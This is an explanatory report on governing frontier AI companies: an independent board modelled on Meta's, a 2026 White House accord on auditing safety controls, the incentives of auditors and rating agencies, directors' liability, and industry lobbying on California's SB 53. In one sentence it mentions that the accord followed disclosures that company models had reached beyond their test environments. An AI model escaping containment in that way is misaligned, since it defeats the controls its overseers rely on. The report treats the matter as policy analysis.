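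The Oversight Board has also begun to review how Meta disables whole accounts, and it hopes to advise other companies, including AI developers. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* cites an April Engadget report that Meta had so far declined to move forward with that plan. In July the board published tests of ten AI models, which found that leading models were less likely to criticise restrictive regimes. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the board.

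### A similar body for AI companies

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) proposed in July that frontier AI developers set up their own independent bodies. The proposal includes three requirements.

- The overseers must be independent and drawn from many parts of the world. They need power to bind the company on some decisions, funding it cannot withdraw, and control over their own membership.
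- They must judge the company by standards that it cannot change whenever convenient. These might be its own prior commitments or international human rights law.
- The public must be able to see what the overseers decide, how they decide it and how the company responds.

Yoshino and Lemos disclose that they sit on the Oversight Board and admit that it is "far from perfect". They also have a stake in the proposal, because the Board wants to work with AI companies and may lose Meta's money after 2028. Their argument therefore needs checking against the record, which supports it only in part.

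The record supports them best on publicity. Outsiders can read the Oversight Board's reasoning and trace Meta's response to each recommendation, which they cannot do for OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust. The record supports them less on standards. They cite Meta's community standards as an example of suitable commitments, but Meta rewrote part of those standards in January 2025. Human rights law is harder for a company to change, but it gives little guidance on questions such as how much testing a model needs before release.

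They cite more than 200 binding decisions and the adoption of roughly 75 percent of recommendations, wholly or in part, as evidence of influence. A board could achieve both and still have no say on the decisions that matter most. For example, an AI company could let an outside body rule on every disputed chatbot answer, obey every ruling, and still decide alone which models to train and when to release them.

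Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to be accountable for "architectural decisions" before a catastrophe, and they call for a defined remit, but they do not specify whether the overseers could stop a release. The Oversight Board mostly reviews decisions that Meta has already made. This often works for posts, because Meta can restore one it should not have removed, but it would work badly for a dangerous model that people had already copied or misused. The overseers would need to see the evidence before the release, and the company would have to wait for their answer. Meta has never given its Oversight Board the power to hold up a product launch or a policy change in this way.

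## Hired auditors and board safety committees under the 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord under which outside auditors would check safety controls that operate while a model is still in training. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed for their companies, Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. The auditors would step in earlier than Meta's Oversight Board, which usually sees a decision only after the company has made it.

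The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no new legal duties.

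### Four layers and three lines

The accord commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length. These layers resemble the Institute of Internal Auditors' "three lines" model, which banks use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the staff who make loans or trades and must control the risks they take. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

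| Layer in the accord | Closest counterpart at a bank |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous capabilities and unintended access to other systems | First line, with some second-line monitoring |
| An internal team that checks the controls and ensures that the company fixes any problems | Second line and internal audit combined |
| An external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended | External auditor, outside the three lines |
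| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of the above | The board's audit or risk committee |

The second layer differs from the bank model because the accord gives checking and repair to the same team. Internal auditors at a bank are supposed to stay out of designing and repairing controls, because they would later have to judge their own work. The accord also does not require the team to be independent of the managers who want to release the model. A company could still choose to separate checking from repair.

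The accord also has no counterpart to the bank supervisor, who can inspect a bank and order changes. Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of an AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), but the accord gives the task force no power to examine the companies. Even with supervisors, the three lines did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank's failure, and the committees that Dodd-Frank required at other banks did not measurably reduce risk.

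### What the accord leaves out

MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reported that the original text set no deadlines and has no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. The text does not require companies to publish what their auditors find, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, which might mean delaying a model, but management could also release the model first and fix it later.

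The lack of a common standard may matter most. The Indian newspaper Business Standard points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until they do, an auditor has to assess whether controls operate "as intended", and because the company decides what is intended, the auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, raised a similar objection, telling the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

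Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, thinks the accord should also have defined who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then audits them. She also warns that an auditor may agree to examine so little that a favourable report misleads customers. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from strict entry requirements, but both problems are well known in financial auditing.

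There is a case for keeping audit methods flexible at first, because nobody has yet established how best to audit a frontier model, and a detailed rule written in 2026 could force companies to keep using poor tests. The accord allows that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The same reasoning does not justify leaving open who chooses the auditor or who reads the report, since neither depends on the state of the science.

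### The December deadlines

On 3 December the task force met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and the White House announced the first dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to:

- form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026;
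- have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027;
- "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to the accord but still called it nonbinding. The dates make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably use to judge the controls, and the promise about the board committee is the weakest of the commitments.

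OpenAI had already taken some of these steps. In November it named four outside groups to examine its models and controls, and it has had a board-level safety committee since 2024. Anthropic said in September that it would allow outside evaluators into the company. It had no designated risk committee at the end of 2025, so it will have to create one or give the task to an existing committee. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX joined the December commitments, but their commitments are not evidence that they have acted.

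Calling a committee "independent" will also mean different things at different companies. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so even directors with no other tie to him depend on him for their seats. Anthropic's trustees choose a majority of its directors and could appoint people willing to oppose management, although the founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trust.

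### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on when paid auditors tell the truth comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since the 1990s, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013.

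Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years, 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back to some plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
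- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from their chimneys, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors wrote down whatever number would let the plant pass. Some had probably not taken a measurement.

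Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants in both groups during the same period reported more honestly at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest or more skilled auditors.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

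A simple inequality shows why the new system changed auditors' behaviour. Let *V* be the value of a client's future business and *q* the chance of losing it after an honest bad report. Let *D* be what an auditor loses if somebody exposes a false report, and *p* the chance of exposure. A false report pays if

*q* × *V* > *p* × *D*

Suppose that *V* is 100, *q* is 50 percent, *D* is 500 and *p* is 2 percent. The auditor's expected loss is then 50 from telling the truth and 10 from lying. Random assignment removes most of the expected loss from telling the truth, because the plant no longer decides whether to rehire the auditor. Repeat checks increase the expected loss from lying. If they raised the chance of exposure to 20 percent, that loss would be 100, and the auditor would lose less by telling the truth even if plants still chose their auditors.

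Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which had the larger effect, and either could have been enough by itself. A government that copied only the central fund, for example, could not be sure of the same result.

AI audits are harder to replicate than the Gujarat audits. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and get a comparable number, but two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model would misbehave outside a test. Gujarat also had many audit firms, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model, and companies will worry about giving all of them access to secrets. A lottery among three or four evaluators is still possible. Each would expect to audit the same company again, but the company could not reward it with the next contract.

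The plants' response also depended on the regulator, which could fine the worst offenders or close them down. Truthful reports helped the regulator decide where to use those powers. Under the accord, an honest report goes to the company's own board committee, which may or may not act on it.

### Credit ratings after 2008

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, show how hard it is to change who pays. Investors paid for ratings until the early 1970s, when the large agencies began charging the companies and banks that issue the bonds. Before 2008, the agencies gave top ratings to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. The commission Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

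Bad ratings alone do not prove that the payments were to blame, since the agencies also used poor models and nearly everyone underestimated the fall in house prices. The 1970s offer a cleaner test, because Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and its rival Standard & Poor's did not do so for corporate bonds until 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while it was the only one charging issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The timing suggests that payment affected the ratings, although higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate.

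An issuer can also benefit from choosing among agencies even if every agency is honest. Suppose that each of three agencies has a 20 percent chance of mistakenly giving a bad security a good rating, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

An issuer that can get ratings from all three rating agencies and publish only the best one will get a good rating for a bad security almost half the time. A frontier AI developer that consults several evaluators and reports only the most favourable result would have the same advantage. Requiring the developer to disclose every evaluator it hired and every report would remove much of that advantage.

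In May 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democratic senator, that would have stopped issuers of complex securities, such as those built from mortgages, from choosing which agency rated them first. Issuers would still have paid for that rating, but a new board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, would have assigned the agency.

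The final version of Dodd-Frank replaced the amendment with an instruction for the SEC to study the problem and then create an assignment system, unless it decided that another approach would be better. The SEC published the study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May. In 2014 it adopted rules that, among other things, kept an agency's sales staff away from its rating decisions. It never created the assignment system, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

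Opponents of the amendment reasonably argued that agencies that receive work regardless of quality have less reason to improve, and that investors might treat an agency chosen by the government as officially approved. The Gujarat experiment suggests an answer to the first objection, because auditors there earned more for accurate readings. But ratings are harder to check, since a bond may take years to default.

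### Audit rules in California and Illinois

State legislators have considered several ways to regulate AI auditors. Their proposals can be judged by who picks the auditor, who pays and who sees the report.

California's SB 813, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by the model. Developers would still have chosen whether to seek a certificate and which approved body to ask. The approved bodies would have reported to the attorney general and the legislature each year, which would have given officials some chance to notice a lenient certifier.

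This design has a weakness that the credit-rating agencies also had. If certifiers depend on developers' fees, the one with the easiest test will attract the most business, and the legal defence makes an easy certificate more valuable. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a certifier that abused its position, but would first have to discover the abuse. Regularly retesting a sample of certified models would help more than an annual report written by the certifier.

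The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required anyone who performs an AI audit under state law to register with a state agency, and would have let people report misconduct by registered auditors. In the inequality above, this would have raised both the chance of exposure and how much an auditor stood to lose from it. But companies would still have chosen their own auditors, so honest auditors could have continued to lose clients.

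Illinois' SB 315, which also concerns AI audits, raises the same three questions. An audit requirement guarantees auditors some work, but each developer can still switch auditors unless the law restricts its choice. A state could reduce developers' influence while still having them pay, by collecting the fees in a fund and drawing auditors from an approved list. It could also require the auditor to send the full report to the company and a public agency at the same time, with a shorter version for the public without security details.

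### When shareholders can sue directors for poor oversight

A board committee that receives a worrying audit report has a legal reason to take it seriously, at least in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Since a 1996 case about a healthcare company called Caremark, shareholders there have been able to sue directors for failing to oversee the business. They can win by showing that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about a central risk, or that directors had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings.

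A 2019 case about Clovis Oncology, a small drug company, illustrates the second way. Clovis had no drugs on the market and depended heavily on an experimental lung cancer treatment. The trial's rules counted a patient as responding only if a second scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. Clovis told investors that about 60 percent of patients had responded, but that figure included unconfirmed responses. In November 2015 it published the confirmed rates, which were 28 and 34 percent at two doses, and its share price fell by about 70 percent in a day.

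Shareholders said the directors had done nothing after receiving reports showing that the company was counting unconfirmed responses. The judge let the case proceed, reasoning that directors must be especially careful to monitor compliance with rules on which the whole business depends.

The Boeing case, decided in 2021, mainly illustrates the first way. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and managers had no set procedure for reporting safety problems to directors. The judge allowed the main claims against the directors to continue. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

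Neither judge found the directors liable, because both rulings only allowed the cases to go forward. Under these rulings, an AI company's directors still risk the accusation made against Boeing's board if they set up no safety reporting, and the one made against Clovis's board if they receive reports and ignore them. The accord's fourth layer shifts the risk from the first accusation to the second, since a committee that regularly receives auditors' findings cannot easily claim ignorance.

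The reports also help shareholders find out what directors knew. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records before they sue, and the Boeing complaint drew heavily on such records. A 2025 amendment limited most inspections to formal documents such as minutes and the materials that directors receive. Those materials would usually include an auditor's written report to a board committee, but might not include a manager's email.

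This could also make reports less useful. Lawyers may advise auditors to deliver bad news by phone or to describe a serious flaw as an "opportunity for improvement". A company might route the audit through its lawyers to keep the findings confidential. Requiring auditors to list unresolved problems by severity in their reports would make such evasion harder.

### Why these suits rarely succeed

The judge in the Caremark case called failure of oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and even a feeble response to a warning may protect directors. They must also present specific evidence at the start, before they can demand most of the company's internal documents.

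Courts distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most claims against the directors of Citigroup over its losses on risky mortgages, because directors are allowed to take risks that turn out badly. In 2022 another judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. Shareholders complained that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge thought the oversight was poor, but found no lawbreaking that the directors had overlooked and no evidence of bad faith.

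The SolarWinds case is a discouraging precedent for enforcing the accord through shareholder suits. The accord is not a law, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. If a state required the same audits, directors who knowingly let the company skip them would be much more exposed to such suits.

Even a successful suit would do little for the public. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to the people its model harmed. Few shareholders would sue over a risk that has so far been profitable. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets some companies block such suits by shareholders who own less than a threshold the company chooses, up to 3 percent of the stock. At a company worth $1 trillion, that could mean a holding of $30 billion.

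## Industry influence on the public bodies that oversee AI

Shareholder lawsuits and company-chosen auditors only partly protect the public, so much of that work falls to legislators and government agencies. AI companies try to influence legislators and agencies too. Several groups of researchers have studied how, and most have counted attempts at influence, which are easier to observe than changes in policy.

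### What researchers have counted

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of industry influence, based on 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

The researchers showed the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss and how they see it, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and company control over what policymakers learn in 9.

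The list may have prompted some of these answers, and the counts show what well-placed observers had noticed, not how often each method works. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, although few AI rules existed at the time. Wei and colleagues also cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023 and that industry had hired 85 percent of them.

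Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of industry influence, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and searched for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around existing laws.

The results depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that researchers shared in a private forum, but in only 3 percent of the 75 sampled from Reuters. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled these differences by discussion.

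Some of the mechanisms do not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company can behave badly by ignoring copyright law, for example, without influencing a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether any mechanism changed a rule, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. A count of news reports is not enough to support that recommendation.

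In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied what companies formally submit to regulators. American agencies usually invite public comments before they make a rule. One worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited.

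Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. The researchers' model gives the expected number of citations as roughly

4.01 × *g* × *L*^1.261

where *L* is the comment's length relative to a typical comment, and *g* is 1 for a business, 1.67 for a trade association, 2.32 for a civil society group and 2.40 for a university. At typical length, a business cites about 4 sources and a university between 9 and 10. Universities cited far more research, while businesses relied mostly on websites.

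This is evidence against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with research. But the comparison holds length constant, and part of the concern is the total volume. By the same formula, a business comment of twice the typical length cites about as many sources as a university comment of typical length. Businesses also submitted 709 comments, more than any other group. Citation counts also leave out a company's own data, which it may supply without citing anything, and private meetings, where it can make its main arguments.

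Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments changed any rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to public comments, they made no change to the binding text.

### California's SB 53, from draft to law

To find out whether influence changed a rule, researchers have to track changes to its text. California's SB 53, written by state senator Scott Wiener and signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, has one of the fuller records. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047. Lawmakers had already softened that bill under pressure from technology companies, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, but 165 companies and organisations still opposed it.

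Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. They received more than 60 responses to their draft, at least a quarter each from industry, academia and civil society (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). Wiener based SB 53 on the final report. In July 2025 an Assembly committee strengthened his bill by requiring outside audits, despite industry objections (*California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, Bloomberg Law, 2025).

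The audits were gone within eight weeks. An official analysis, California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading, SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists 13 recent changes to the bill. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes others. The main ones were:

| Provision | Before the late amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
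| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summary sent to the state |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Report if it could create a safety risk | Report only if it causes injury or death |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees in safety roles only |
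| Deaths that count as a catastrophe | 100 | 50 |

Most of these changes suited the industry. Three trade groups, including the state chamber of commerce, thanked Wiener for the "improvements" but still opposed the bill. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and no special whistleblower rules for AI.

The change to the bill that most closely matches an industry request concerns whistleblowers. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders revealing trade secrets, according to Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill. Legislators narrowed the whistleblower protection days before the final votes.

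Other changes went against the industry's wishes. The trade groups objected to any threshold based on a company's size, but the amendments kept one and raised it. The amendments also lowered the required number of deaths from 100 to 50, so the law covered more disasters, and they gave smaller developers of very large models some basic disclosure duties.

Newsom's influence is the main alternative explanation. He had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills, and Wiener needed his signature on this one. At a hearing on 11 September, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode said the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, and brought the bill closer to the experts' report. That may be true of the new duties for smaller developers. But an effort to match the report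 cannot explain the loss of audits or the narrower whistleblower protection, because the experts had recommended outside audits and protection for contractors.

Newsom may have wanted a weaker law because he worried about California's economy or because companies had persuaded him, and the text would be the same either way. Wiener's office declined to say who had asked for individual edits, and the legislature withheld any direct communications with him.

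SB 53 comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The experts' report gives an unusually clear account of what the public interest required, and the law's provisions on audits and whistleblowers moved away from that toward what the industry wanted. Companies deliberately sought some of the changes, but nobody has shown how much of the shift they caused.

The result was weak capture at most, since California still gained something from the law. Large developers must now publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents. Accounts differ on how far the whistleblower clause was weakened. San Francisco Public Press argues that it mostly protects people only after harm has occurred, but the committee's chair told the hearing that it covers activities posing "a specific and substantial danger" to the public.

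The EU used a code of practice for general-purpose AI models because formal standards would have taken too long. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code. Birhane and colleagues say that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. But companies were meant to take part in the drafting, and not all of them got what they wanted, since Meta refused to sign the final version.

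### Election spending

Companies can also try to influence who writes the rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Meta started its own super PAC to resist regulation. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

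Much of the campaign money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation comes from the companies that new laws would regulate. Anthropic's donation may help candidates who want stricter rules, but those candidates will also have a reason to listen to Anthropic about what the rules should be.

Campaign spending alone is poor evidence of influence on policy, because donors tend to choose candidates who already agree with them. It could also have an effect that doesn't appear in voting records, if a legislator drops a bill for fear of facing a well-funded opponent.

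New York provides somewhat better evidence of industry influence. In 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill stricter than California's SB 53. Leading the Future and OpenAI lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to make it match the California law. She then sent legislators a draft that replaced the bill's entire text with language "taken nearly verbatim from California SB 53", according to a City & State report quoted by San Francisco Public Press. The bill's sponsors resisted and kept some stronger provisions. Hochul may have had her own reasons for wanting the two states' laws to match, but the draft was what the lobbyists had asked for. Once California had weakened its bill, companies could present the weaker version as a reasonable standard for other states.

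### What the public institutes can demand

Any agency that enforces AI rules needs to know what the models can do. The American and British governments set up institutes in 2023 to test advanced models, and the European Commission created its AI Office in 2024.

| | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | Commerce Department | Science and technology department | European Commission |
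| Access to models before release | Companies agree to it | Companies agree to it | Companies often agree, but the Commission can demand access to evaluate a model on the EU market |
| Power over a model | None | None | The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw it |
| Early resources | Up to $10 million in 2024 | £100 million from 2023 | More than 140 staff planned |

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. It is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

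The American and British institutes depend more on the companies' goodwill. A New York Fed examiner worried that hard questions would discourage Goldman Sachs from volunteering information, even though the law required the bank to hand it over. No such law supports testers at these two institutes, and a company that dislikes a report could offer less access next time. Reducing access would also hurt the company, because government experts can find dangerous flaws before customers or criminals do, and a public refusal would look bad.

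Staff move in both directions between AI companies and the institutes. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. As with bank examiners, such moves do not by themselves show that anyone was lenient, and the institutes could hardly do their work without people who have built these models. Birhane and colleagues cite a more troubling case. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the French AI developer Mistral and a shareholder in it while he still had contacts in government.

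With public funding, the institutes don't have to rely on companies' money, but politicians can cut it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of American export controls on AI chips. Congress did not give the bureau that enforces them enough money to do so properly, even though the controls often had support from both parties.

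President Trump chooses who fills the two posts that lead his AI task force, so political interference is a more direct danger than capture by industry. However, a company that persuades the president may not need to persuade his appointees. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is one of the two leaders, can already demand documents and sue companies for deceiving consumers. Neither appointment gives the Commerce Department's testers a right to examine a model.

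### Do large companies want strict rules or weak ones?

Stigler's theory predicts that large AI companies will seek rules that keep out rivals. Rules with fixed compliance costs can do this because those costs are much harder for a small company to bear. If complying with a law costs $2 million, that is 0.2 percent of a $1 billion training run but 20 percent of the budget of a start-up that spends $10 million.

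A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to match it. Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 fits this account, since it said the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its rivals already followed. The trade groups' demand that SB 53 cover developers of any size fits it too, because it would have brought more small rivals under the law. But the trade groups also had a reasonable safety argument, which also appears in the experts' report, that a small company can build a dangerous model.

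SB 53 would do little to limit competition because its full duties apply only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with a very large amount of computing power. Only three of the experts interviewed in 2024 discussed companies using AI policy to limit competition. One of them thought companies did not yet have this goal because they had not yet turned their models into successful products, but that reason has since become much weaker.

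There is more evidence that companies mainly want weak rules or none. Most of the experts expected this, and the industry's trade groups opposed both California bills. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with California's rules, which could have spared it separate state requirements.

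Anthropic's support for SB 53 is a partial exception. The company warned that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Five months later it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. SB 53 makes large developers follow their published safety plans but does not prescribe what the plans must contain. Anthropic could therefore sincerely support the law and remain free to weaken its own commitments.

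### The case for licensed private regulators

Ball also doubts that technology companies often lobby for barriers against rivals, but he still thinks a single government regulator for AI would be a mistake. It would depend on companies for technical knowledge and might come to defer to them. Other powerful groups would also put pressure on it. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all lose work to AI, and each could lobby the regulator to slow AI down or to require a licensed professional to check its output. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

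His alternative resembles California's SB 813. The government would license several private bodies, and developers that chose to meet one body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies could hire staff and adopt new technology faster than a government agency, and competition between them would show which methods worked. Companies might also trust a neutral private body with commercial secrets that they would not share with an agency that could punish them.

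Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes private oversight of this kind, but his argument does not depend on that affiliation. He is right that a central regulator would face pressure from many sides, and that officials often know less than the companies they regulate. He concedes that the American and British institutes have, by most accounts, managed to hire capable experts.

Developers could choose the least demanding private body, as they could with SB 813's certifiers. The government is supposed to prevent this by overseeing these bodies and withdrawing licences from the bad ones. But companies could then lobby the licensing agency, much as they would a central regulator.

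Competition between private regulators might still make capture harder, because a company would have to influence several of them to weaken oversight across the industry. But a company that only wanted lenient treatment for itself would need to influence just one. To catch that, the licensing agency would have to test some of the approved models itself, which would require a legal right to see them and much of the expertise that private regulators are meant to supply.
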